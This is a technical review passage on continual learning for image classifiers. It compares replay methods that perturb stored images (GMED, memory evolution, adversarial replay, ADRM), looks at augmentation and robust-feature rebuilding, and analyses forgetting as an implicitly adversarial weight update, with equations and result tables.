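Jin, Sadhu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Editing of Memory Examples for Online Task-free Continual Learning*, introduced gradient-based memory editing (GMED). It makes a stored image more sensitive to the damage that the next update would do. The method takes a trial step on the incoming batch, which changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and then changes the stored image $x$ so that its loss rises more between the two:

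$$x' = x + \alpha\,\nabla_x\big[\ell(x;\theta') - \ell(x;\theta) - \beta\,\ell(x;\theta)\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the term with $\beta$ keeps the image from also becoming hard for the current network. GMED then discards the trial weights, trains on the edited image together with the new batch, and replaces the original image in the buffer with the edited one.

This direction can differ considerably from that of an ordinary attack. Suppose a linear classifier computes the score $2x_1 + 0x_2$, and the stored image $(1,\ 0.5)$ belongs to the positive class. A trial step on the new task would change the weights to $(1.5,\ -1)$, which lowers the image's score from 2 to 1 and raises its logistic loss from 0.13 to 0.31. FGSM would lower only the first input, because the current classifier ignores the second. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, GMED changes the image to about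 $(0.95,\ 0.77)$, almost entirely through the second input. Training on the edited image then raises the second weight more than training on the original would, which counteracts the decrease that the new task's step would cause.

On split CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images and a single pass over the data, GMED raised accuracy from 33.3% to 34.8%. The gains on split MNIST, CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet were between 0.8 and 1.6 points. Jin and colleagues also computed the edit that would best protect all earlier training data, which a real continual learner couldn't do. GMED's edits had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 to this ideal edit on split MNIST, but only 0.04 on rotated MNIST, hardly better than a random direction.

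Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Task-free Continual Learning by Distributionally Robust Memory Evolution*, start from the observation that a small buffer is an uncertain guide to the old data. They therefore train on a bad case among the distributions that the stored images could plausibly have come from. In practice, the method changes each replayed batch over five steps and leaves the originals in the buffer. One variant uses the update

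$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\nabla_x\big[\ell(x_t) + \beta\,g(x_t)\cdot g(x_{\text{raw}})\big] + \sqrt{2\alpha}\,\xi_t,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, $x_{\text{raw}}$ is an unaltered stored image and $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise. The first term makes the image harder to classify. The product of gradients is large when the altered image would still move the weights in a similar direction to the original. A second variant replaces the random noise with a force that pushes the images in a batch apart, and a third adds momentum. On split CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 33.3% to between 36.5% and 37.8%.

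In Retrospective Adversarial Replay, the target is a particular new image. Kumari, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective Adversarial Replay for Continual Learning*, also begin with a trial step on the incoming batch. They pair each replayed image $x$ with the new image $x_{\text{new}}$ of another class whose features are closest under the trial weights. Two gradient steps then look for an image $z$ that solves

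$$\min_z\ \lVert \phi_{\theta'}(z) - \phi_{\theta'}(x_{\text{new}})\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

If the network has just received its first images of birds, an altered version of a stored airplane still looks like an airplane, but its features are closer to those of the most similar bird. The network trains on the new batch, the original stored images and the altered ones, all with their correct labels. The altered images add examples where the network is most likely to confuse old and new classes, which is where the small buffer has the fewest.

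The three methods used the same kind of network, a reduced ResNet-18, and 500 stored images on split CIFAR-10, so their gains are roughly comparable:

| Method | Direction of the change | What stays in the buffer | Accuracy, plain replay → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMED | larger rise in loss after the next update | edited image | 33.3% → 34.8% |
| Memory evolution | higher loss now, with noise or repulsion | original image | 33.3% → 37.8% |
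| Retrospective Adversarial Replay | features of the nearest new image | original image | 31.9% → 40.4% |

### Would random changes help as much?

All three methods do two things at once. They give the network more varied images, and they choose the variation deliberately. A control with random changes of the same size can separate the two, and Kumari and colleagues ran one:

| Replay with | CIFAR-10, 200 stored: accuracy | forgetting | CIFAR-10, 500 stored: accuracy | forgetting | CIFAR-100, 10,000 stored: accuracy | forgetting |
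|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no changes | 25.7% | 51.3 | 31.9% | 39.0 | 26.0% | 17.1 |
| random changes | 28.5% | 41.9 | 38.3% | 30.2 | 26.3% | 14.4 |
| GMED | 30.4% | 39.0 | 38.3% | 27.7 | 25.5% | 13.5 |
| targeted changes | 33.2% | 37.6 | 40.4% | 25.1 | 29.8% | 10.8 |

On CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images, targeted perturbations raised accuracy by 8.5 points and random ones by 6.4. With 200 stored images, the gains were 7.5 and 2.8 points. On CIFAR-100, random perturbations gave almost no gain. The direction of the perturbation therefore matters, but on CIFAR-10 a good part of the benefit comes from perturbing the stored images in any direction.

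The lower forgetting scores mostly reflect better retention of earlier tasks. With 500 stored images, the average best accuracy on each task (final accuracy plus four fifths of forgetting) was 63.1% for plain replay and 60.5% with targeted changes. The network therefore learned each task slightly less well, which lowered final accuracy by 2.6 points, but forgetting less raised it by 11.1 points. By contrast, GMED's forgetting on CIFAR-100 was 3.6 points lower than that of plain replay, but its final accuracy was also lower, so the whole reduction came from learning less to begin with.

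Jin and colleagues found that random changes to stored images did not help on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 33.3% for plain replay, 32.3% with random edits, and 31.7% with edits along the sign of the loss gradient (the FGSM direction). These differences may be chance, since the standard deviation for plain replay was 3.9 points. If they are real, the most likely reason is that Jin and colleagues overwrite the stored images. Training draws as many stored images as new ones, so each of the 500 slots is edited about 100 times over a stream of 50,000 images. Random steps partly cancel, so 100 of them typically move an image about ten times as far as one, but steps along the gradient can move it much farther. A small change that would help once may ruin an image when repeated this many times. Wang and colleagues also report that overwriting the originals slightly lowered accuracy in their method.

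The sign-gradient edit isn't always harmful, though. When Jin and colleagues combined it with a replay method that picks the stored images most affected by the next update, accuracy rose from 34.4% to 35.8%.

Random noise may also explain part of the gain from memory evolution. With the step size that Wang and colleagues give for CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 0.01$, the noise in the printed formula has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.14$ per pixel value at every step. The gradient term would match this only if the gradient for that pixel value were about 14, far larger than expected. So either the code scales the noise down, or the variant with random noise trains mainly on noisy images. The variant without it still gained 3.2 points over plain replay, so noise can't explain all of the gain.

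### How ADRM works

*Adversarially Diversified Rehearsal Memory (ADRM)* (Khan, Rasool and Bouaynaya, 2024) uses a simpler change than any of these methods, applying one FGSM step to stored images. It draws the strength $\varepsilon$ uniformly between 1/255 and 16/255. The average, 8.5/255, is close to the limit used in most attack experiments on CIFAR-10, but some images change by about twice that. Because the network and the random strength keep changing, the same stored image gives a different perturbed copy each time.

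ADRM divides the perturbed copies into those the network now misclassifies and those it still classifies correctly. Khan and colleagues argue that the network learns from the misclassified copies where its classes border each other, while the correctly classified copies preserve the existing boundaries. The network then trains on the original stored images and a fixed share of each group (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%).

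As ADRM is described, dividing the perturbed copies into misclassified and correctly classified groups has little effect on training, because the method takes the same share of each. Suppose it perturbs 100 stored images and the network misclassifies 60 of the perturbed copies. At a ratio of 10%, training uses 6 misclassified copies and 4 correctly classified ones. Drawing 10 of the 100 copies at random would give the same mixture on average. The published comparison doesn't include a variant that trains on only one group, which would test the argument for the division.

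Khan and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 with a buffer of 1,024 images on CIFAR-10, which they split into nine, five or two tasks. In the nine-task version, the network first learns airplane and automobile, then one class at a time. Training took 200 passes over the first task and 128 over each later one, so memory overfitting had far more time to develop than in the single-pass experiments.

### Clean accuracy with ADRM

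Khan and colleagues ran each experiment five times and report these final accuracies:

| | Nine tasks | Five tasks | Two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 67.62% | 75.97% | 80.26% |
| ADRM, 10% | 74.76% | 80.59% | 83.95% |
| ADRM, 25% | 72.39% | 79.15% | 85.39% |
| ADRM, 50% | 69.20% | 76.14% | 81.41% |
| ADRM, 75% | 68.59% | 76.36% | 80.17% |
| ADRM, 100% | 65.39% | 76.21% | 82.86% |
| FOSTER | 74.61% | 80.40% | 83.89% |
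| MEMO | 80.60% | 85.93% | 87.81% |

At a ratio of 10%, ADRM beat plain replay by 7.1 points with nine tasks, 4.6 with five and 3.7 with two. In all three splits, it was within 0.2 points of FOSTER, which expands the network for each task and then compresses it. MEMO, which adds specialised layers for each new task, was 4 to 6 points better than ADRM.

Khan and colleagues report only final accuracy, so the results don't show directly how much of ADRM's gain came from reduced forgetting. If ADRM learned each new task as well as plain replay did, its 7.1-point gain with nine tasks would mean about 8 points less forgetting. The table also gives no standard deviations, so the smaller differences, such as those between the 50%, 75% and 100% ratios with five tasks, are hard to interpret.

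With nine tasks, accuracy fell steadily as the ratio rose, and at 100% it was 2.2 points below plain replay. With two tasks, 25% was better than 10%, and 100% was better than 50%. Of the ratios tested, 10% is a reasonable choice, but the best value seems to depend on the number of tasks.

The decline with nine tasks is surprising if perturbing stored images protects old classes. Khan and colleagues suggest that a larger share of perturbed images makes the network worse at learning new tasks. The network could also learn to treat the perturbation as a sign of an old class, because only images of old classes carry it during each task. Clean test images lack the perturbation, so the network might mistake old classes for new ones. The same batches also contain the original stored images, which should limit this effect. Accuracy on each task would distinguish the two explanations, because the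 first predicts losses on the newest classes and the second predicts losses on the old ones.

### ADRM on corrupted images

On CIFAR-10-C, ADRM had the highest average accuracy of the eleven methods for 15 of the 19 corruption types, including Gaussian and impulse noise. ADRM probably makes the network more tolerant of image damage, rather than better at classification in general, because MEMO was 4 to 6 points more accurate than ADRM on clean images but less accurate on most corruption types.

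The count of 15 doesn't show how large the lead was, and Khan and colleagues present the accuracies only as curves. Training also included random changes to brightness and contrast, two of the 19 corruption types, so those two were not entirely unseen for any method that used the same augmentation.

Khan and colleagues interpret low accuracy on corrupted images as forgetting, but they tested the networks only after the last task, so their results don't show whether accuracy on these images fell over time or was already low when each task was first learned.

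### ADRM under attack

Khan and colleagues also tested the networks on three sets of perturbed CIFAR-10 images, made with FGSM and two versions of PGD. One version limits the change to each pixel value, and the other limits the total length of the change. The ADRM variants did best on all three sets, and MEMO did worst.

For these images, Khan and colleagues cite their group's earlier paper, *Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, whose perturbations came from a separate VGG16 network. If they reused that paper's images, the tests measure only how well ADRM withstands perturbations transferred from another network, not attacks computed using its own weights.

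Wang and colleagues did attack their trained networks directly, after training that altered only the stored images. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 2.0% with plain replay to at most 8.2% with memory evolution. The two variants with random noise reached about 8% and the one without it only 4.2%, which again suggests that the noise contributes to the improvement. On CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, accuracy under the same attack rose from zero to about 3%. Under PGD, the best variants were 4 to 12 points better than plain replay, depending on the strength of the attack. Despite these improvements, the networks remain easy to fool. ADRM's perturbations may protect better or worse than these, but finding out would require attacking its trained networks directly.

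The text on ADRM states that robustness improved as the share of perturbed images rose, and that the 10% variant did best under attack. These statements seem to conflict, but both can be true if the first refers to accuracy lost and the second to accuracy remaining. For example, if an attack lowered the 10% variant's accuracy from 75% to 50% and the 100% variant's from 65% to 45%, the 100% variant would lose 20 points instead of 25 but still end up less accurate. Without a table of accuracies under attack, we can't check whether this happened.

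### Does ADRM reduce feature drift?

Khan and colleagues claim that ADRM keeps the features of stored classes stable. Their evidence is a series of t-SNE plots for airplanes and automobiles, made after each of the nine tasks with images at several perturbation strengths. The two classes stay in separate clusters with little movement under ADRM, but increasingly overlap under plain replay, PODNet and MEMO.

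The t-SNE plots alone are weak evidence about drift, although growing overlap between airplanes and automobiles is a plausible sign of trouble. The plots don't separate drift from the network's sensitivity to the perturbations, and they cover only the first two of ten classes. According to the text, they show the networks' class scores, not an earlier layer, so overlap may mean only that the head confuses the two classes, even if the features below it still separate them.

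The CKA results don't measure drift either, because Khan and colleagues compared different methods with one another rather than the same network at two stages. They found that the methods' features were similar on clean images and much less similar on perturbed ones. On perturbed images, the methods whose features most resembled ADRM's, such as DER and PODNet, were also more accurate.

They conclude that these methods share features that help them withstand perturbations and forget less. The same pattern could have a simpler explanation. If two networks represent clean images similarly and a perturbation disturbs neither of them much, their features will also be similar on the perturbed images. If it disturbs one of them badly, the similarity drops. Resemblance to ADRM on perturbed images may therefore just be another measure of a network's robustness to them.

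The last evidence is a set of pictures showing what each network responds to in the class "automobile". ADRM's pictures show tyres and body frames, while those for the other methods look more scattered. The pictures are suggestive, but they cover only one class and include no measurements.

### Would ordinary augmentation do as well?

Flipping, cropping and recolouring stored images also adds variety, without computing gradients. Zhang, Bifet and colleagues (2022) explain in *Repeated Augmented Rehearsal* why this should help replay. If every batch contains equal numbers of new and stored images, each of the $m$ stored images counts $N/m$ times as much as each of the $N$ new ones, and the risk of overfitting to the stored images grows with this ratio.

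In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary replay with and without augmentation, using 2,000 stored images and 50 passes per task. CORe50 contains pictures of everyday objects, and CLRS contains satellite images.

| | $N/m$ | Tasks | Without augmentation | With augmentation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLRS | 1.1 | 5 | 33.5% | 35.7% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.25 | 20 | 17.0% | 28.3% | 11.3 |
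| miniImageNet | 2.5 | 10 | 20.4% | 32.6% | 12.2 |
| CORe50 | 6 or more | 9 | 30.2% | 44.5% | 14.3 |

The gains increase with the ratio, as expected from this argument, but the ratio can't be the only factor, because CLRS and CIFAR-100 have nearly the same ratio and very different gains. One difference is that CIFAR-100 has 20 tasks, so its first stored images go through many more rounds of replay. ADRM's gains also grew with the number of tasks, even though the ratio was lowest with nine tasks (about 5, compared with 24 for two).

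In the single-pass setting, Zhang and colleagues found that augmentation alone lowered accuracy on three of their four datasets, because the network had too little time to learn from the more difficult images. Repeating each update several times without augmentation also lowered accuracy on three of the four, because the network overfitted the buffer. Their method, Repeated Augmented Rehearsal (RAR, an abbreviation it shares with Retrospective Adversarial Replay), combines the two. For each new batch, it makes ten updates, each with a fresh draw of stored images and new random alterations. It raised accuracy by 9 to 17 points over plain replay.

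The method alters new images as well as stored ones, but altering only the stored images gave most of the benefit:

| Ten updates per batch, 2,000 stored images | miniImageNet | CORe50 | CLRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay with one update | 20.0% | 24.0% | 18.7% |
| Altering only stored images | 27.4% | 38.6% | 28.8% |
| Altering only new images | 24.5% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Altering both | 30.0% | 39.3% | 28.6% |

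Altering only the new images also helped. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the loss changes over the ten updates. Without augmentation, the network soon fits the new batch almost perfectly, so its loss on that batch falls to a tenth or less of its loss on the stored images. The remaining updates then train almost entirely on the buffer. Augmentation counteracts this by keeping the new images difficult. Adversarial perturbations would also keep them difficult, but would interfere more with the old classes because they can move an image towards another class, which flips and crops are not designed to do.

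On split CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images, ordinary augmentation raised the accuracy of plain replay from 33.3% to 46.3%, much more than did two perturbation methods, GMED and memory evolution. Adding GMED to augmentation raised accuracy by another 1.2 points, and adding memory evolution raised it by at most 1.6. The augmented version also used more replay, because it replayed both an altered and an unaltered copy of each stored image. But Jin and colleagues found that replaying more stored images did not improve accuracy for a related method, so the extra copies probably don't explain the gain.

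On CIFAR-100, the same augmentation lowered accuracy from 20.1% to 18.3%. The difficulty there was mainly too little training rather than memorisation of the buffer, since even a network that saw all the classes in random order reached only 18.7% after a single pass. The kind of augmentation matters too. Kumari and colleagues found that blending pairs of stored images did not help plain replay on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images (24.9% with blending, 25.7% without), but it raised the accuracy of Retrospective Adversarial Replay from 33.2% to 37.2%.

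ADRM's training already included flips, crops and changes to brightness and contrast, so its gain of 7.1 points with nine tasks came on top of augmentation. GMED and memory evolution added much less to augmentation, although ADRM's perturbation is the simplest of all. The long training may explain the difference, since more passes cause more overfitting to the memory, which the perturbation can reduce. But the gain may also come from the additional copies of stored images that ADRM replays, and any kind of noise might have worked as well as FGSM. The results table doesn't include replay with random noise or replay with the same number of unaltered extra copies.

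Both controls would be easy to add. The first would draw $\varepsilon$ from the same range and randomly add it to or subtract it from each pixel value, so that the images change by the same amount but in a random direction. If ADRM still performed better, the gradient would explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues did not test their networks on corrupted or attacked images, so the same experiment should also measure whether ordinary augmentation can match ADRM on CIFAR-10-C, where its advantage over the other methods was clearest.

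## Do robust features explain why some models forget less?

Hikmat Khan, Nidhal Bouaynaya and Ghulam Rasool, who also proposed ADRM, argue in three other studies that a continual learner's robustness and forgetting depend on the features in its training images. The idea comes from research on adversarial attacks, where "robust feature" has a precise meaning.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. Each entry of a network's feature list $\phi_\theta(x)$ is one such function. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, and with $f$ scaled to mean zero and variance one, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

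$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

Suppose one pixel is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label in 90% of images, while another is $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ and matches it in 95%. Scaling both to variance one gives the features $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_2 = 10x_2$, whose average agreements with the label are 0.8 and 0.9. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.2, the worst-case agreements are 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. The second feature is more useful on clean images but not robust, and ordinary training does not penalize a model for using it.

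To make a dataset with mostly robust features, Ilyas and colleagues first train a network adversarially. Let $g$ be its last layer of features before the head. For each training image $x$, they take an unrelated training image as the starting point and change it by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{x_r}\ \lVert g(x_r) - g(x)\rVert_2.$$

The result $x_r$ gets the label of $x$. The starting image was chosen at random, so whatever remains of it is unrelated to the label. The useful patterns in $x_r$ should therefore be those that the adversarially trained network relies on.

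On CIFAR-10, new networks were trained on the rebuilt images without adversarial training and tested on ordinary images. The attack was PGD, with the L2 norm of the change to each image limited to 0.25.

| Training images | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Ordinary | adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% |
| Rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% |
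| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% |

In the control, shown in the last row, rebuilding images the same way with an ordinary network gave no robustness, so the benefit came from what the adversarially trained network had learned, not from the rebuilding. Ilyas and colleagues note that the procedure can be seen as a form of distillation, with the images transferring one network's knowledge to another.

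### Training and replaying with robust images

Khan and colleagues used these robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 in *Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, the earliest of the three studies. They split the classes into nine tasks, with two classes in the first and one in each of the rest, and stored 16,000 images for replay, almost a third of the training set. Buffers that mixed two kinds of image held equal numbers of each.

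| Training images | Buffer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ordinary | 88.20% |
| Ordinary | ordinary and robust | 85.99% |
| Ordinary | ordinary and non-robust | 82.72% |
| Robust | robust and ordinary | 83.12% |
| Non-robust | non-robust and ordinary | 80.40% |

On clean images, replacing half of the ordinary buffer with robust images lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, but this also halved the number of ordinary images. Robust replay was 3.3 points better than non-robust replay, which is a fairer comparison because both buffers held 8,000 ordinary images.

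The network trained on robust images had the highest accuracy on 12 of the 19 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C. It also did best under the transferred attacks, followed by the network with robust images only in its buffer. The two networks with non-robust images did worst on every corruption type. Robust images therefore seem to make a continual learner more tolerant of noise, much as they do for a network trained on all classes at once. It is unclear whether they also reduce forgetting, because the study reports average accuracy but no forgetting score for each task.

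Khan and colleagues base a claim about forgetting on how accuracy changed over the nine tasks. The network trained on robust images was initially as accurate as the best network, but its accuracy fell steeply at the second task. The network trained on non-robust images started at about 45%, rose to 52% after the second task and kept improving. They conclude that non-robust features carry knowledge that transfers between classes, while robust features are specific to each class.

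There are reasons to doubt this. An accuracy of 45% on two classes is no better than guessing, although Ilyas and colleagues reached 87.68% on all ten classes with non-robust images. The buffer's design alone could also produce the rise. If images enter the buffer only after their task, the network first sees ordinary images of a class once it has moved on to the next class. It could learn the old classes from these images and fail completely on the newest class, whose images are all non-robust. Its average accuracy could then be at most 1/2 after two tasks, 2/3 after three and 8/9 after nine, so accuracy would rise with the number of tasks even if nothing transferred between classes.

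The same design could explain why accuracy fell for the network trained on robust images. During the second task, only old classes appear as ordinary images, so the network may learn to associate ordinary images with old classes and misclassify ordinary test images of birds. Measuring accuracy on each task separately would show whether the newest class was the problem.

### Images rebuilt by a continual learner

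In *The Importance of Robust Features in Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool (2023) used the same rebuilding procedure but replaced the adversarially trained network with an "oracle", a continual learner trained with replay and a buffer of 1,000 images. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 by matching the oracle's response to each image, then trained new continual learners on the rebuilt dataset.

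| Final accuracy | Nine tasks, ordinary images | Nine tasks, rebuilt images | Two tasks, ordinary images | Two tasks, rebuilt images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.11% | 13.0% | 45.31% | 51.48% |
| EWC | 19.39% | 25.71% | 46.73% | 54.07% |
| Replay | 55.06% | 75.86% | 63.9% | 80.77% |
| DER | 52.42% | 70.13% | 71.6% | 87.32% |
| PODNet | 55.14% | 72.71% | 80.09% | 85.82% |

Replay gained almost 21 points with nine tasks. A network without protection against forgetting gained only 2 points. It still forgot nearly everything, since its accuracy of 13.0% is close to the 11.1% of a network that knows only the last task. Better images alone therefore can't substitute for replay. They may make replay more effective, perhaps because rebuilt images of a class vary less, so a few stored ones represent the class better.

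These results don't contradict the lower clean accuracy in the 2022 study, because "robust" has a different meaning here. In 2022 it meant that a feature withstands adversarial perturbation. In 2023 it means that a feature stays useful as the network learns more tasks. The group's next paper, Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool (2024), in *Brain-Inspired Continual Learning*, states the new definition formally. A feature $f_t$ of the network after task $t$ is robust if

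$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{k}}\big[y\,f_t(x)\big] \ge \gamma_t \quad\text{for every task } k \le t.$$

This formula doesn't include a perturbation, so a feature can meet the condition and still be easy to attack. The 2024 paper notes that its rebuilt images look like adversarially altered ones, and takes this as a sign that features can be robust in the new sense but not in the old one.

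The new definition is also nearly circular as an explanation of forgetting. A feature counts as robust if it still predicts the labels of old tasks after the network has learned new ones, which is close to saying that the network has not forgotten them. The claim that images rebuilt by one network help a different network remember is more interesting, because the experiments could have shown it to be false.

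### What does the oracle pass on?

Khan and colleagues describe extracting features after each task, but their algorithm applies a single oracle to the whole dataset. If that oracle was trained on all ten classes, the rebuilt airplane images emphasise whatever distinguishes airplanes from birds and ships as well as from automobiles. A learner whose first task contains only airplanes and automobiles would then receive information about later classes, which an ordinary continual learner doesn't have at that stage.

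The network trained on the oracle's images reached 76% accuracy, while the oracle itself reached about 55% if it was roughly as accurate as ordinary replay with nine tasks. A student can outperform its teacher if the teacher's features still separate the classes but its classification head maps them to the wrong labels. Replay-trained networks often forget in this way. The rebuilt images would pass on the features, and the correct labels would compensate for the faulty head.

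The experiment lacks a control that Ilyas and colleagues included for adversarial robustness, in which they rebuilt the dataset in the same way with a different kind of network. Here, that could be an ordinary network trained on all ten classes at once. If its images also raised replay to 76%, the benefit would come from distilling a trained network's knowledge, and features that survive continual learning would play no special role. A much smaller gain would support Khan and colleagues' explanation. A second control could rebuild each task's images with an oracle trained only on the tasks up to that point, which would remove the information about future classes.

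Khan and colleagues already carried out part of the first control in the 2024 study. They rebuilt some airplane images with a jointly trained network and with an adversarially trained one, to show that the three kinds of network respond to different patterns. They compared the images by eye and did not train continual learners on them.

### Rebuilding only the stored images

The 2024 method, Robust Rehearsal, needs no oracle. After each task, the learner itself rebuilds the stored images, using only what it knows at that point. For a stored image $x^{c}$ of class $c$, the method starts from an image $x$ of another class and minimises

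$$\alpha\lVert x - x^{c}\rVert_2^2 + \sum_i \beta_i \lVert f^i(x) - f^i(x^{c})\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\lVert f(x) - f(x^{c})\rVert_2^2$$

over 30,000 steps. Here $f^i$ are the outputs of the network's intermediate blocks and $f$ its class scores. The buffer then holds both the original and the rebuilt image. After every later task, the method updates the rebuilt image with the new network, starting from its previous version. Khan and colleagues compare this to the way the brain revises memories, and call it re-consolidation.

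The loss is zero when $x$ equals the original image $x^{c}$ and, because of the first term, positive everywhere else. Perfect optimisation would therefore return the original. The rebuilt images differ from it only because gradient descent stops before reaching it, so the number of steps and the learning rate help determine what the "robust" image looks like.

On CIFAR-10 with nine tasks, Robust Rehearsal reached 77.34% with replay, slightly above the 75.86% with the oracle's images. Across replay, DER and PODNet, each with nine, five and two tasks, it did better than the oracle's images in six of nine comparisons. The learner no longer has access to future classes, so leaked information about them can't explain the whole gain for replay.

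But some of the gain over ordinary replay may come from unequal training. The accuracies for ordinary replay, DER and PODNet are identical to those in the 2023 paper, where networks trained for 64 passes per task. The 2024 paper specifies 200 passes for the first task and 128 for each later one. If Khan and colleagues reused the old results, the networks with Robust Rehearsal trained at least twice as long as the ones they were compared with. In the group's ADRM study, which used the same number of passes as the 2024 paper, ordinary replay reached 67.62% with nine tasks and 1,024 stored images. Compared with that result, the gain from Robust Rehearsal would be about 10 points instead of 22, although the ADRM study used a different network.

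A separate experiment varied the size of the buffer with nine tasks:

| Stored images | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 28.91% | 31.54% | 41.91% | 55.77% | 65.94% | 73.26% |
| Robust Rehearsal | 42.77% | 47.01% | 59.20% | 76.42% | 80.56% | 85.06% |

Khan and colleagues write that the two methods differed only in the addition of rebuilt images. If these come on top of the stated buffer size, Robust Rehearsal has twice as many images to replay. Even against ordinary replay with twice the buffer size, it is 3 to 11 points ahead in this range, so the number of images alone doesn't explain its lead. With five tasks and 128 stored images, though, it falls 3 points behind (42.78% against 45.82%).

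The gains also appeared on CIFAR-100 with six methods and on a dataset for judging a helicopter's attitude from cockpit video. Surprisingly, DER with Robust Rehearsal improved on CIFAR-100 as the number of tasks grew, from 76.39% with five tasks to 81.74% with 20, while ordinary DER got slightly worse. The 20-task result is within 3 points of joint training.

None of these experiments shows that the rebuilt images work because of their features. A rebuilt image is partly an unrelated picture and partly the stored one, so it also adds variety to the buffer. A simple control would be to blend each stored image with a picture of another class and keep the stored image's label, and another would be to rebuild the images with a randomly initialised network. Khan and colleagues did not attack the networks trained with Robust Rehearsal, so we don't know whether features that help with old tasks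 also help against perturbations.

### New-task updates as an attack on old knowledge

A different link between forgetting and adversarial attacks concerns changes to the weights. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, ask why a new task does so much damage to an old one. After training on the old task, its loss $\mathcal{L}_1$ is close to a minimum. A later update $\Delta\theta$ then raises it by about

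$$\mathcal{L}_1(\theta+\Delta\theta) - \mathcal{L}_1(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian with respect to the weights. (FLAIR's Hessian described curvature with respect to the image.) In most directions the loss hardly curves at all, and in a very few it rises steeply. A random update in a network with millions of weights would almost entirely miss the steep ones.

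To measure whether real updates miss them, Peng and colleagues define the alignment

$$\alpha = \frac{d\;\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{tr}(H)\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert_2^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. This is the curvature along the update divided by the average curvature over all directions. For a random update it is about 1. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and its loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in all others. If a tenth of the update's squared length lies in the steep direction, then $\alpha = 1000 \times (0.1 \times 100)/100 = 100$. That update raises the old loss 100 times as much as a typical random one of the same length.

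In one experiment, Peng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer on the first two of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, without replay or any other protection. Across their experiments, nearly 10% of the new-task update lay in the steepest 0.06% of directions, and $\alpha$ was around 1,000. Random weight changes of the same size caused almost no forgetting. The alignment persisted over the first 80 training steps. It also appeared when the old task was classifying images and the new task was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similarity between the tasks' data can't be the only cause.

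Their explanation is that both tasks pass through the same weights. Consider a network with two linear layers, $W_2W_1x$, where training on the old task has left

$$W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the new task has an error of 1 in both outputs, the gradient for $W_1$ is $W_2^\top(1, 1)^\top x^\top = (3,\ 0.1)^\top x^\top$, so the first row of $W_1$ changes 30 times as much as the second. For the old task, $W_2$ multiplies a change in the first row by 3 and one in the second by 0.1, so with a squared loss, a change to the first row does 900 times as much damage as an equal change to the second. Training on the new task therefore makes its largest change where the old task is most sensitive. The earlier layers similarly compress the inputs of both tasks into the same few directions.

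Trained networks tend to have weight matrices like this $W_2$, with a few strong directions and many weak ones. For a linear network with $L$ layers of width $n$, and under simplifying assumptions, Peng and colleagues derive the approximate lower bound

$$\alpha \gtrsim \frac{L\,n}{2\,\operatorname{erank}\big(\Sigma^{2(1-1/L)}\big)}.$$

$\Sigma$ contains the singular values of the old task's correlation between inputs and outputs, and the effective rank, erank, is roughly the number of large ones. With one layer, the exponent is zero, the rank is $n$ and the bound is only 1/2, because there is no other layer to affect the update. With two layers, the bound is $n$ divided by the effective rank, or about 78 for 784 inputs and an effective rank of 10. Measurements on MNIST showed the same jump between one layer and two.

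The theory covers only linear networks and the first step of training on the new task. The update is "adversarial" only in a loose sense, because it is meant to reduce the loss on the new task. An attacker with full access to the weights could raise the loss on the old task much more.

### Blocking the steep directions

Gradient projection methods such as GPM already prevent part of this damage by keeping a layer's outputs on old images roughly constant. Peng and colleagues propose backward gradient projection (backGP), which also restricts updates based on the gradients flowing back from later layers. In the example, backGP would block changes to the first row of $W_1$, which $W_2$ amplifies.

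These are the results for GPM on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks. Spectral regularisation is a penalty that keeps all directions of a weight matrix about equally strong. Forgetting is how far accuracy on a task falls from its level right after the model learned that task.

| | Accuracy when first learned | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 88.08% | 69.95% | 18.14 |
| with spectral regularisation | 92.45% | 77.56% | 14.89 |
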